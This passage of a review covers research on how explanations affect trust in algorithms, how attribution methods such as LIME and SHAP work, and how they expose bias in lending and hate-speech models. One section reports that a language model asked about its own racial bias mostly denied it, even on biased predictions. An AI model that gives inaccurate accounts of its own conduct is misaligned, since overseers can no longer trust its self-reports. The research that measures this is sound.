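| Why the algorithm was designed as it was | 46.5% | 4.19 |
| How it calculated each number, step by step | 39.9% | 3.93 |
| Both explanations | 35.7% | 4.33 |
| Its running profits beside their own | 48.2% | 4.84 |

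People who received both explanations followed the algorithm in about 11 rounds out of 30, while those with the black box followed it in 13 or 14. Participants would have earned about 10% more on average by always accepting the algorithm's number, and only 52 of the 609 earned more than it did.

The step-by-step explanation of the calculation seems to have caused the fall, since explaining the design alone made no difference. But the smaller fall among people who saw only the calculation could be due to chance. From participants' comments, Altintas and colleagues concluded that people who could reproduce the algorithm's calculation wrongly believed they could improve on it. Tapestry's professional stock allocators were overconfident in much the same way. They have little in common with bread-shop players recruited online, so the similarity makes both findings more believable.

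### Feedback on results

The bread-shop participants who saw the algorithm's profits beside their own trusted it more than any other group did. This comparison is not quite fair, because Altintas and colleagues recruited that group in September 2022, four months after the others. Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024) ran a better test in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*. They recruited 1,511 people for two experiments and randomly assigned them to every condition.

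Participants read about couples who had met at a speed-dating event and estimated the chance that each couple would want a second date. They then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. Some saw no explanation, some saw which facts most influenced the model's estimates in general, and some saw which facts most influenced its estimate for that couple. Half of the conditions also gave outcome feedback, telling participants after each final answer what the couple had actually done.

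Ahn and colleagues measured how far people moved towards the AI's estimate:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − first estimate).

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the AI's estimate, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it. Someone who starts at 40%, sees the AI's estimate of 60% and settles on 50% has a weight of 0.5. Ahn and colleagues call this weight behavioural trust, but it measures reliance.

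Neither kind of explanation reliably increased trust in the AI. Outcome feedback had a larger and more dependable effect. This fits the hospital interviews, where clinicians said they had learned to rely on an alert by watching it on their own patients. But participants' estimates became only slightly more accurate. With feedback, some people overshot, moving from 40% to 65% when the AI gave 60%, and others moved away from the AI's estimate. When people took the AI's advice and then learned that their own first guess had been better, they relied on the AI much less in later cases and often went against it. This was often an overreaction, because one bad outcome is weak evidence about a model that predicts probabilities.

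Some organisations can supply outcome feedback more easily than others. A nurse usually finds out within days whether a patient got worse, but a lender never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. The lender's staff therefore see only some of the model's mistakes.

### Showing people the whole model

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested the most complete form of explanation, showing people every weight in the model. Across four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the selling prices of New York apartments with help from a linear regression. In the first experiment, the model used either two inputs (floor area and number of bathrooms) or eight, and participants either saw its weights or did not. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, so only the way the model was presented could make a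 difference.

People who saw the weights of the two-input model understood it and were the best at guessing what it would predict. However, they followed it no more closely than people who saw the eight-input model as a black box followed theirs, even though the model was more accurate than the participants, who would have gained by following it.

The researchers also included two apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms, for which the model's predictions were far too high. People who could see the weights were less likely to correct these errors, probably because the weights drew their attention away from the apartment. In the third experiment, participants made their own estimate before they saw the model, and those who could see the weights corrected mistakes better than participants with visible weights had in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, some participants saw a note pointing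 out that the apartment was unusual, and for them, seeing the weights made almost no difference to whether they corrected the errors.

Members of the public who priced apartments in an unfamiliar city deferred too much to a readable model when it failed, whereas Tapestry's employees deferred too little. This may be because the employees had opinions about their own stores and could use what they saw of the model to question its output. The members of the public had less knowledge with which to question it, and they had more to read. Publishing the weights of a tool such as the Deterioration Index could therefore help auditors without making nurses more likely to respond to an alert or notice a faulty one.

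### Too much explanation, and explanation without content

Kizilcec (2016) studied how the amount of explanation affected trust in an online course where students graded one another's work and an algorithm calculated the final marks. Students who got a lower mark than they expected trusted the grading less, unless they had read an explanation of how it worked. Giving them still more information reduced their trust again. Among students who got the mark they expected, the amount of explanation made no difference. Explanations may therefore matter most to people who have received bad news, such as a claimant whose benefit has stopped, and a page of calculations could easily earn less of their trust than a paragraph would.

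Eiband and colleagues (2019) asked whether an explanation needs any content to make people trust a system. Psychologists had already found that people are more willing to grant a request that comes with a reason, even when the reason conveys nothing. For a hospital alert, an empty explanation of this kind might read "this patient has a high score because the model calculated a high risk". In a small laboratory study, they gave people a prototype food recommender with real explanations, empty explanations or none. The empty explanations produced about as much stated trust as the real ones.

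A chatbot's citations can also raise trust even when they give its answer little support, according to experimental evidence cited in *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), an analysis of how people question chatbots' answers.

A supplier could therefore raise its customers' trust with very inaccurate explanations of its model. If staff report more trust after an explanation panel is added to their screens, that doesn't show that the panel describes what the model does.

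### When trust and reliance diverge

Stated trust is also a poor guide to what people do. In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) asked 298 people to imagine working in a university's student support office. Each participant read the records of 15 second-year students and predicted whether each would graduate or drop out, with advice from a simulated AI that was right in 11 cases. Half saw the AI's prediction straight away. The others answered first and could change their answer after seeing the prediction. In each half, some participants also saw the three facts that best supported the prediction.

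The correlation between participants' stated trust and how often they agreed with the AI was only 0.25, so trust accounted for about 6% of the variation in agreement. People may agree with a system they distrust because they reached the same answer themselves. Participants who answered first changed their minds only 35% of the time when the AI's answer differed from theirs.

The effect of explanations on trust depended on whether people gave their own answer before seeing the AI's prediction. Among those who answered first, average trust on a five-point scale was 3.34 with explanations and 3.20 without. Among those who saw the prediction immediately, it was 3.09 with explanations and 3.25 without. An explanation may reassure someone who has already studied the case and can recognise the reasons, which would also help explain the contradictory results in earlier research. Explanations had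 no significant effect on how often people agreed with the AI or accepted its mistakes.

Requiring people to answer before they saw the AI's prediction made them accept more of its wrong predictions, even though some designers recommend this step as a protection against blind agreement. The participants were paid volunteers making decisions about imaginary caseloads, and the reasons they saw came from fixed rules, not from a real model. A support officer who had to face the students might behave differently.

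In the bread-shop experiment, trust and reliance moved in opposite directions. Participants who faced steady demand rated their trust at 4.82 out of 7 and followed 37.5% of the algorithm's recommendations. Those who faced erratic demand rated their trust at only 3.82 but followed 48.3%, probably because they doubted their own judgement even more than the algorithm.

Higher trust may also lead people to check less. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on AI-assisted fact-checking, participants who trusted the AI more were more likely to follow its advice and use its explanations, but less likely to use the underlying evidence. One participant who had used the evidence explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". These are correlations, and careful people may both trust less and check more. Still, they are a reason not to treat a rise in trust as a success.

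### Does public disclosure raise citizens' trust?

Citizens rarely choose whether a public body uses an algorithm on them, so whether they trust it is a separate question from whether it gets used. *Complete transparency, complete simplicity* (BritainThinks, 2021) reports research for the UK's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation on what the public would want to know about such algorithms. Over about four weeks, 32 people took part in online exercises and video discussions about algorithms in parking, recruitment and policing.

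Almost none of the participants had known that public bodies used algorithms, apart from a few who remembered the one that set A-level results in 2020. After discussing examples, they wanted every category of information to be available somewhere. They did not expect to read it unless something went wrong for them, and assumed that journalists and researchers would look through it on their behalf. Their trust depended mainly on the setting, especially how likely a bad result seemed and how much harm it would do.

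BritainThinks concluded that publishing information might raise trust, but was unlikely to raise it much because few people would know to look for it. It thought signs, letters and local announcements were more likely to raise trust. Participants thought these should describe the algorithm and its purpose, and tell people where to ask questions. They gave technical details the lowest priority.

This is useful evidence about what to put in a letter, but weaker evidence about trust. The participants were predicting their own reactions and had spent weeks discussing a subject that most people never think about. A better test would compare trust in areas where a council sent such letters and areas where it did not.

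The public may care more about who made a system than how it works. Cech and Wagner (2019), whose work Atf and Lewis describe, helped residents of a Vienna district design a tool that calculated their carbon footprints. The residents valued the explanation of its data and methods, but it barely affected whether they intended to use the tool. They trusted the tool largely because researchers, not a profit-seeking company, had made it. Tapestry's employees had similarly relied on their colleagues' involvement.

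### When explanations raise or lower use

An explanation is more likely to persuade people if it agrees with what they already believe. In *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?*, Wan, Belo and Zejnilović (2022) ran a field experiment at a public employment agency in Europe, where counsellors rated newly unemployed people's risk of staying out of work for a year as low, medium or high. Counsellors at six job centres saw a model's assessment and could keep or override it. At three of the centres, they also saw the six facts that had contributed most to it, according to SHAP, a widely used feature-attribution method. Counsellors became relatively more confident in the final assessment when those facts matched their own ideas about what causes long-term unemployment.

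Wan and colleagues argue that this extra confidence was unwarranted. SHAP might show that being over 56 raised a person's score in the model, but a counsellor can easily mistake this for evidence that age causes unemployment. Explanations could also reduce use in the same way, if unfamiliar reasons make a counsellor less confident in a correct assessment. With only six job centres, some of the difference could be due to the centres themselves, although the researchers thought this highly unlikely.

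The form of an explanation also affects how much people rely on a system. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) compared two types of counterfactual explanation. These explanations describe what would have to be different for the model to give another answer. A point counterfactual gives a single value, such as an income of £30,000 at which a loan would have been approved, while an interval counterfactual gives a range of such values. Only the interval version significantly increased reliance compared with no explanation. This may be because a range shows people more of the model's rule, which they can apply to the case in front of them.

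Even that effect disappeared when the experimenters hid key facts about the case. Participants in every group then followed the AI most of the time, at similar rates. People who cannot form their own view have little choice but to accept the advice or guess, so an explanation can hardly increase use. The same probably applies to a call handler who sees a fraud score but not the claimant's file.

An explanation is most likely to reduce use when the user is confident, has an opinion about the case, and can see a method simple enough to second-guess. Experienced nurses using a hand-calculated warning score are in roughly that position. Whether lower use does harm depends on who is right more often, the user or the system. It did harm at Tapestry and in the bread shop because the models were better than the people overruling them, but a nurse is right to ignore a score that is nearly always wrong.

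If a model deserves more use, an organisation can let people change its output instead of explaining it further. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) confirmed an earlier finding by Dietvorst and colleagues that people are significantly less averse to an algorithm when they can adjust its predictions. Participants in the earlier experiment could make only small adjustments. That would suit a stock allocator who wants to send 13 handbags when the model recommends 12. It would be harder to apply to a hospital alert, because a nurse can only answer it or not.

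## How do explanation methods work, and what does bias look like in their output?

Many of the explanations in these experiments listed the facts that had most influenced a prediction. Such a list may not help a job counsellor judge one case, but an auditor might still use it to look for bias. What the auditor can learn depends on how the method produced the list.

### One applicant, two models

Suppose a lender scores applicants on their income and on a postcode index, both scaled from 0 to 1. Half of the applicants belong to group a and half to group b. Mean income is 0.5 in group a and 0.4 in group b, and the mean postcode index is 0.7 in group a and 0.3 in group b. The lender starts with a group-aware model, which takes a point off every member of group b:

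score = 2 × income + 3 × postcode index − 1 × membership of group b.

Membership is 1 for people in group b and 0 for everyone else. The average score is 3.1 in group a and 0.7 in group b. The lender then deletes the last term, which leaves a group-blind model:

score = 2 × income + 3 × postcode index.

Group a still averages 3.1, and group b now averages 1.7. With either model, the lender approves anyone who scores at least the average for all applicants, which is 1.9 for the group-aware model and 2.4 for the group-blind one.

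One applicant from group b has an income of 0.6 and a postcode index of 0.3. This applicant scores 1.1 with the group-aware model and 2.1 with the group-blind one, and the lender refuses the applicant under both models. The main explanation methods give different kinds of reasons for the refusal.

| Method | What the applicant learns | What the person running it needs |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | Which inputs matter in a simple imitation of the model near this case | The model's outputs for altered applications |
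| SHAP | How far each input moved the score from the average | Outputs for altered applications, and a sample of other applicants |
| Gradients | How fast the score would change if an input changed slightly | Access to the inside of the model |
| Occlusion | How the score changes without a given input | Outputs for altered applications |
| Counterfactual explanation | What would have to be different for a yes | Outputs for many altered applications, or gradients to speed up the search |

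### Imitating the model near one case

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which explains a complicated model's output for a single case by fitting a simple model, called a local surrogate, to the complicated model's behaviour near that case. To explain a lender's decision on an application, for example, LIME makes many altered copies of the application with some inputs switched off and runs the lender's model on each. It then fits a weighted sum of a few inputs to the scores, counting copies closer to the original more heavily, and presents the weights in that sum as the explanation.

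In symbols, the explanation of a case x is

argmin over g in G of [L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)].

Here f is the lender's model, g is a candidate from a family G of simple models, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, such as a ban on using more than K inputs. L measures how badly g imitates f near x:

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) × [f(z) − g(z′)]².

Each z is an altered copy of the original x, and z′ records which of its inputs are on (1) or off (0). The weight πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²) shrinks as the distance D between the copy and the original grows, and σ sets how quickly it shrinks.

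For a table of numbers, switching off an input can mean substituting the average applicant's value. The group-blind model then gives four possible copies:

| Income | Postcode index | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (own) | 0.3 (own) | 2.1 |
| 0.6 (own) | 0.5 (average) | 2.7 |
| 0.45 (average) | 0.3 (own) | 1.8 |
| 0.45 (average) | 0.5 (average) | 2.4 |

The sum 2.4 + 0.3 × (income on) − 0.6 × (postcode on) reproduces all four scores. So according to LIME, the applicant's income raised the score by 0.3 and the postcode lowered it by 0.6. If the explanation were limited to one input, that input would be the postcode.

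The fit is perfect only because the lender's model is itself a weighted sum. A neural network's output may change irregularly even for inputs close to the applicant's, and then no weighted sum will match it exactly. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest showing users an estimate of how well the imitation fits.

LIME works without access to the model's internals. It spends most of its time running the model on thousands of altered copies of the input. In 2016, explaining one output of a random forest with 1,000 trees took under three seconds on a laptop, and explaining one output of a large image classifier took about ten minutes.

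Switching off an input means deleting a word from a text or greying out a patch of similar pixels in a photograph. When a classifier mistook a husky for a wolf, LIME's explanation highlighted the snow in the background. Using words and patches as units also limits what an explanation can reveal. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as retro. The tint is in every patch, so no selection of patches explains the label.

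### Sharing out the distance from the average

SHAP starts from the average score and divides the distance to the applicant's score among the inputs. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based it on a rule that Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for sharing a team's winnings among its players. The method reveals the applicant's inputs one at a time and records how much each one moves the expected score. It does this for every possible order and takes the average:

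φᵢ = Σ over S ⊆ F∖{i} of [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

F is the set of all M inputs, S is a subset that leaves out input i, and v(S) is the expected score when only the inputs in S are known. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the members of S come before i.

With the group-blind model, revealing income first moves the expected score from 2.4 to 2.7, and revealing the postcode then moves it to 2.1. In the other order, the score goes from 2.4 to 1.8 and then to 2.1. Either way, income contributes +0.3 and the postcode −0.6. The order makes no difference for a weighted sum if the method treats the inputs as independent, and the formula reduces to

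φᵢ = weight × (applicant's value − average value).

Order matters when inputs interact. Lundberg and Lee give the example of a sickness score that is 0 for a patient with no symptoms, 5 for a patient with either a fever or a cough, and 2 for a patient with both. For a patient with both, the first symptom counted adds 5 and the second subtracts 3, so averaging over the two orders gives each symptom a contribution of (5 − 3) ÷ 2 = 1. When they asked people recruited online to divide the credit, the answers matched SHAP much more closely than the other methods they tested.

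SHAP contributions always add up to the distance from the average:

Σ φᵢ = f(x) − average of f.

For the applicant, 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.3, which is 2.1 − 2.4. LIME's contributions do not generally add up like this, because its weights for closeness are a rule of thumb. Lundberg and Lee proved that LIME's fitting procedure produces Shapley's values if a copy with k of the M inputs switched on gets the weight

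(M − 1) / [C(M, k) × k × (M − k)],

where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k inputs from M. This version, Kernel SHAP, also needs only the model's outputs.

Computing exact Shapley values becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows. For a model with 31 inputs, like the Deterioration Index, the calculation covers 2³¹ subsets of inputs, or about 2.1 billion, unless the method can take a shortcut. Kernel SHAP estimates the values from a sample of the subsets. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) also describes TreeSHAP, which computes exact values quickly for models made of decision trees but needs access to the trees.

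SHAP users also have to decide how to fill in the inputs that are not yet known. The usual shortcut draws them at random from other applicants, as if income and postcode were unrelated. The alternative uses only values that are plausible given what is already known. Suppose that people with a postcode index of 0.3 have an average income of 0.4, and people with an income of 0.6 have an average postcode index of 0.6. With the alternative method, revealing the postcode first lowers the expected score from 2.4 to 1.7, because a low postcode index also suggests a low income. Averaged over both orders, income contributes +0.5 and the postcode −0.8, compared with +0.3 and −0.6 under random draws for the same model and applicant.

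Sarpong and Commey report that researchers disagree about which version to use. Random filling may test the model on combinations of inputs that no real person has, while plausible filling mixes up what the model does with how people differ. The two versions can therefore give an auditor contradictory answers about bias. If the auditor adds group membership to the inputs, random filling gives it a contribution of exactly zero with the group-blind model, but plausible filling can give it a nonzero one, because learning that someone belongs to group b lowers the expected score from 2.4 to 1.7. The figures for the lender below use random filling.

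### Gradients and occlusion for text and images

A gradient is the rate at which the output changes as one input changes slightly. For the group-blind model, it is 2 for income and 3 for the postcode index for every applicant. Computing gradients for a neural network requires access to its inner layers, which outside auditors often don't have.

Multiplying each gradient by the applicant's value gives contributions of 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 for income and 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 for the postcode, which add up to the score of 2.1. The postcode now seems to have helped the applicant, whereas its SHAP contribution was −0.6. Both figures are correct, because this calculation compares the applicant with someone whose postcode index is zero, while SHAP compares the applicant with the average.

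A gradient can also be zero for an input that matters. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of an output that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. When the input is 2, the gradient is zero, even though the output would have been lower with an input of 0. Their solution, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the real input x:

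contribution of i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα.

Between 0 and 2, the gradient is 1 for half the way and 0 for the rest, so the average gradient is 0.5 and the contribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is the whole change in the output. In general, the contributions add up to f(x) − f(x′).

The contributions depend on the choice of baseline. If the baseline is the average applicant, income contributes +0.3 and the postcode −0.6, the same as with SHAP. If it is the average member of group a, they contribute +0.2 and −1.2. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black picture as the baseline for images and, for text, an input in which the numbers representing each word are all zero. With a black baseline, a pixel that is already black always gets a contribution of zero, even if the model relies on that pixel being dark. Grad-CAM, another method for images, uses gradients from a late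 layer of the network to produce a coarser map of the regions that count towards a label.

Explanation methods can divide credit for the same score differently among the inputs. Suppose a score is the smaller of two inputs, which are 1 and 3, and both baselines are 0. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the input of 1, while Shapley's rule gives half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues considered the choice between them somewhat subjective.

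Occlusion is simpler and needs only the model's outputs. The user covers a patch of an image or deletes a word, runs the model again and records the change. If the lender's model also read a covering letter, and deleting the word "maternity" raised the score from 1.9 to 2.3, that word's contribution would be −0.4. Replacing the applicant's income with the average gives a contribution of +0.3, and doing the same for the postcode index gives −0.6, both the same as before. The results are harder to interpret when inputs interact. For the patient with a fever and a cough, removing either symptom raises the sickness score from 2 to 5, so each symptom contributes −3, and the total of −6 bears little relation to the actual score.

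### The smallest change that reverses a decision

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, find a counterfactual explanation by searching for an altered application x′ that reaches a target score y′ while staying as close as possible to the real one:

argmin over x′, max over λ, of λ × [f(x′) − y′]² + d(x, x′).

Increasing λ forces the search towards the target. The distance d adds up the changes to all the inputs, after dividing each by that input's median absolute deviation (MAD), a measure of how much it usually varies:

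d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ.

With the group-blind model, the applicant is 0.3 points short. An income of 0.75 would be enough, and so would a postcode index of 0.4. If the MAD is 0.1 for income and 0.2 for the postcode index, these changes have distances of 1.5 and 0.5, so the search returns the postcode change. This is little help to an applicant who can't move. Wachter and colleagues suggest offering several counterfactuals and considering which facts a person can change.

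With the group-aware model, the applicant is 0.8 points short. Belonging to group a, having an income of 1.0, or having a postcode index of about 0.57 would each be enough to make up the difference. If the lender mentioned only the income, the applicant would not learn that the model penalises group b. As Wachter and colleagues point out, a counterfactual that changes a protected attribute is evidence that the decision depended on that attribute, but one that leaves it unchanged is not evidence that it was irrelevant.

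They demonstrated this with a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam score. For each of five students, they calculated what would have to change for the predicted grade to be average. The three white students would have needed only a different exam score, while the two Black students would also have needed to be white. The same network made all five predictions, but a white student who saw only their own explanation would not have learned that it used race.

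### Bias by name and bias by proxy

SHAP contributions for the lender's two models look like this:

| | This applicant | Average in group a | Average in group b | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | +0.3 | +0.1 | −0.1 | 0.2 |
| Postcode index | −0.6 | +0.6 | −0.6 | 1.2 |
| Membership of group b (group-aware model only) | −0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | 1.0 |
| Total, group-aware model | −0.8 | +1.2 | −1.2 | 2.4 |
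| Total, group-blind model | −0.3 | +0.7 | −0.7 | 1.4 |

For the group-aware model, SHAP shows the bias directly because group membership is listed as a feature. Membership contributes −0.5 for everyone in group b and +0.5 for everyone in group a. The model takes off a full point for being in group b, but the contribution is only −0.5 because SHAP compares each person with the average, and half of all applicants are in group b. If only a tenth were, membership would contribute −0.9 for each of them and +0.1 for everyone else, still a difference of one point.

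When the lender deletes the group term, group membership disappears from the explanation and the other contributions stay the same. The groups still differ by 1.4 points, of which 0.2 comes through income and 1.2 through the postcode index.

The applicant cannot discover this from their own explanation, which now shows only that income added 0.3 and the postcode subtracted 0.6. Somebody in group a with the same income and postcode would get an identical explanation. A person can recognise the postcode index as a proxy only if they know that low values are much more common in group b, which no single explanation shows.

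### Splitting a group gap into contributions

An auditor can get it by running SHAP on every applicant, averaging each input's contributions within each group, and subtracting:

gapᵢ = mean of φᵢ in group a − mean of φᵢ in group b.

Each person's contributions add up to their score minus the overall average. That average is the same for everybody, so it cancels out when comparing two groups, and the gaps in mean contribution for each input add up to the gap in mean scores. For a weighted sum, each input's gap is its weight times the difference between the group means, which gives 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 for income and 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 for the postcode index. The auditor needs to know each applicant's group, even if the model never uses it. A lender that doesn't record ethnicity, in order to avoid discrimination, will therefore find it harder to check whether its decisions are discriminatory.

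Begley, Schwedes and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for fair machine learning*, defined Shapley contributions to unfairness that amount to the same difference between averages. They consider one person's Shapley values less relevant because group fairness concerns statistics about whole groups.

Begley and colleagues tested the approach on census data with a model that predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The gap between men and women in the average predicted probability was 0.193. They then retrained the model with a penalty for relying on sex, which reduced the contribution of sex to zero. The gap fell only to 0.184, and the old and new models agreed on more than 98% of people. The contributions of marital status and family relationship rose. The lender in the example only deleted a term, but if it had retrained its model, the weight on the postcode index might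 have grown too.

A developer can make the contribution of a protected attribute disappear without making the model much fairer. The total is harder to hide, because the contributions have to add up to the gap between groups, which an auditor can measure directly.

The same arithmetic works for other measures of bias. *Explaining quantitative measures of fairness*, a guide that comes with the SHAP software, applies it to average scores and notes that it also suits measures such as equal opportunity. For that measure, the lender would average the contributions only among people who repaid their loans, to find out why those in group b score lower than those in group a.

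*Shapley meets Rawls* (Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard, 2026) added a statistical test of whether a difference between groups in an input's contribution could be due to chance. It also reports each input's contribution for each group before subtracting, because the best remedy may depend on it. If income raises the approval rate for both men and women, but more for men, reducing its role narrows the gap by making both groups worse off. If marital status raises the rate for men and lowers it for women, reducing its role helps women. The lending table can't distinguish these cases because it measures contributions from the overall average, so with two groups of equal size, a positive contribution for one group always appears as a negative one for the other.

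### Is the gap justified?

The split traces most of the lender's gap to the postcode index, but it doesn't show whether the lender is justified in using the index. People in low-index postcodes might be more likely to default, perhaps because local jobs are less secure. Or the index might predict little about repayment and mostly stand in for group membership. The index contributes 1.2 points in either case. To find out which is true, the lender could check its repayment records to see whether, within each group, people in low-index postcodes default more often than others with the same income. If they do, the lender still has to decide whether it is acceptable to hold someone's neighbourhood against them.

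The SHAP guide shows a similar problem in a simulation of 10,000 loan applicants. Men and women in the simulation were equally likely to default, but in one run the data understated women's incomes. The model then rated women as riskier, and SHAP's breakdown of the gap by input correctly traced it to reported income. The breakdown would have looked the same if women had really earned less, so it can't show whether the income figures need correcting.

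The input with the largest contribution is not necessarily the source of the error either. In another run, the training data left out some of the women's defaults. This produced no gap at first, because none of the model's inputs was related to sex. The guide then added a score for how much each customer bought from a fictional brand, and this score differed by sex. The model used it to reproduce the error in the training data, and the split attributed the gap to the score, although the simulation had measured it correctly.

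Splitting a gap can also reveal biases that cancel out. When the simulated data understated both how often women defaulted and how long their job histories were, men and women had about the same average score, so comparing averages would have found no problem. The split showed that the purchase score lowered women's predicted risk and job history raised it, so a woman who didn't buy the brand got a worse score than she deserved.

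The guide added sex as a model input only to separate the two errors. The purchase score's entire contribution moved to sex, while job history's contribution did not change. This suggested that the purchase score error came from faulty training data and the job history error from a faulty input. The reasoning is sound in a simulation where sex has no effect on true default risk, but a real lender cannot assume that.

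### Causes, averages and unequal reasons

*On Explaining Unfairness* (2024) points out that inputs can also affect one another, which a split by input ignores. It describes FACTS, a method that divides a gap among causal paths instead. Suppose that people with higher incomes can afford to live in higher-index postcodes, so that each extra 0.1 of income raises the postcode index by 0.1. The 0.1 difference in mean income between the groups then accounts for 0.1 of the 0.4 difference in their postcode indices, which is worth 0.3 points. Income now accounts for 0.5 points of the 1.4-point gap, either directly or through postcode, and the other 0.9 come from differences in postcode that income does not explain. Someone who thinks that the neighbourhood affects income, and not the reverse, would divide the gap differently.

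Group averages can hide unequal treatment within a group. If the postcode contributed 0 for everyone in group a, but +0.6 for half of group b and −0.6 for the other half, both averages would be zero, even though the postcode affects only group b. *Beyond Demographic Parity* (2023) therefore compares the full distributions of contributions in the two groups, not just the averages. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) does the same for all the inputs together, and rejects one existing measure because it uses averages and so can't detect discrimination by proxy.

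A model may treat groups differently even when its decisions are the same. Popoola and Sheppard describe two hypothetical loan applicants who are identical except for their group. The model approves both, but it penalises one more heavily for debt and rewards the other more generously for income. Comparing approval rates would miss this difference, but comparing how much each feature contributed to the decisions could reveal it, if the explanations accurately describe what the model does.

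## Which hidden biases have explanations exposed?

The strongest evidence that explanations can expose bias comes from hate speech detection. A biased detector might call a comment toxic because it mentions Muslims, but accept the same comment about Christians. In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) tested whether explanation methods give identity words, such as "Muslim", the most weight in the predictions where those words make the most difference.

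### The hate speech test

The researchers used online comments that mentioned a race (Black or white), a gender (female or male) or a religion (Christian, Muslim or Jewish). They left out comments with slurs, because a slur is a fair reason to call a comment toxic. They tested two types of language model. Encoder models, such as BERT, read a whole comment and output a label. The researchers trained these on thousands of labelled comments. Decoder models, such as Qwen3-4B, generate text, and the researchers simply instructed these to answer yes or no.

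For each prediction, Wang and colleagues first ran a paired test:

unfairness = |f(x) − average of f(x′)|.

Here f(x) is the probability that the model assigns to its chosen label for the original comment, and the average is over copies x′ that mention the other groups instead. Suppose a model assigns a 70% probability that a comment about a Muslim neighbour is toxic, 62% when the neighbour is Christian and 66% when the neighbour is Jewish. The average of the last two is 64%, so the unfairness is 6 percentage points.

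They then used an explanation method to estimate how much the identity word had contributed to the original prediction. If a comment had several identity words, they took the largest contribution, whether positive or negative. They repeated this with 16 variants of attribution methods and calculated the correlation between contribution and unfairness for each. When the correlation is high, an auditor can use the explanations to find the predictions most likely to change if the identity changed.

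The correlations for race in one of the two datasets, Civil Comments, included these:

| Method | BERT | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, ignoring direction | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| Occlusion | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| Attention (how strongly the model links words) | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Gradient, overall size | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Gradient, average | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.21 | 0.02 |

The two gradient rows differ only in how they combine the values for each word. A language model represents a word as a long list of numbers, and the gradient method gives a value for each number. If two of those values are +3 and −3, their average is zero, but their overall size is √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2. Averaging can therefore make an influential word look irrelevant.

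Occlusion and the size-based gradient methods also did well for the other types of bias, on the second dataset, and in a smaller test on the sentiment of tweets. But a correlation of 0.66 accounts for about 44% of the variation in unfairness, and 0.32 for only about 10%, so even the best method would miss many of Qwen's biased predictions.

High fidelity did not guarantee that an explanation method would find bias. A common test of fidelity hides the words that an explanation ranks highest and measures how far the model's confidence falls. Occlusion without direction was the best method at finding bias, yet it did very badly on this test with BERT, probably because it also gives high ranks to words that count against the prediction. Hiding those words makes the model more confident. Ignoring direction does no harm when an auditor wants to know whether a word mattered at all.

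Occlusion had an advantage in this comparison because deleting an identity word is very similar to swapping it. An auditor who already has a list of identity words could also measure the unfairness directly by swapping them, which takes one or two extra runs of the model per comment. Occlusion took Qwen about four seconds per comment because it deletes every word in turn. Explanations are more useful when a swap would produce nonsense or the list is incomplete. When Wang and colleagues looked only at the weight on "he", "his", "him", "she" and "her", but measured unfairness with 222 words for each gender, the explanations worked almost as well as before.

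They also ran a small study in which people used the explanations to rate how much race bias had influenced 48 predictions. The ratings had a correlation of 0.43 with measured unfairness when participants saw occlusion without direction, and 0.12 when they saw a gradient-based method that they found easier to interpret. The study had no group without explanations, so it cannot show how much the explanations helped.

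### Explanations against a language model as judge

Wang and colleagues took 4,000 of Qwen3-4B's predictions on comments that mentioned race and flagged the half with the most gradient weight on identity words. Average unfairness was 5.02 percentage points in the flagged half and 0.09 in the rest. They also asked the model whether stereotypes or biases about race had influenced its answers. It answered yes for only 86 of the 4,000, and those 86 had lower average unfairness than the predictions for which it answered no.

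A much larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, flagged 399 of Qwen's predictions. The flagged predictions averaged 4.42 points of unfairness, compared with 2.35 for the others, so the flags were informative, but the model probably missed most of the biased predictions. Asking either model to list the five words that most influenced the answer was less reliable than using gradients.

The contrast between 5.02 and 0.09 probably makes the gradient method look better than it is. When a model is almost certain of its answer, neither slightly changing a word nor swapping the identity changes the probability much. In a typical classifier, a swap that raises a probability from 50% to 62% would raise one of 99% only to about 99.4%. The flagged half may therefore contain mostly uncertain predictions, and the other half mostly confident ones. When Wang and colleagues calculated the correlation between flags and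 unfairness separately for each group and predicted label, the average was only 0.194, though this was still higher than for any of the judges.

The judges' task was also hard because the model had to answer a question about "your previous answer" without seeing how the prediction changed when the identity changed. A judge that could compare the two versions might do better.

### Using explanations to reduce bias

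Developers can also use explanations during training. Wang and colleagues added a penalty to the quantity that training tries to minimise:

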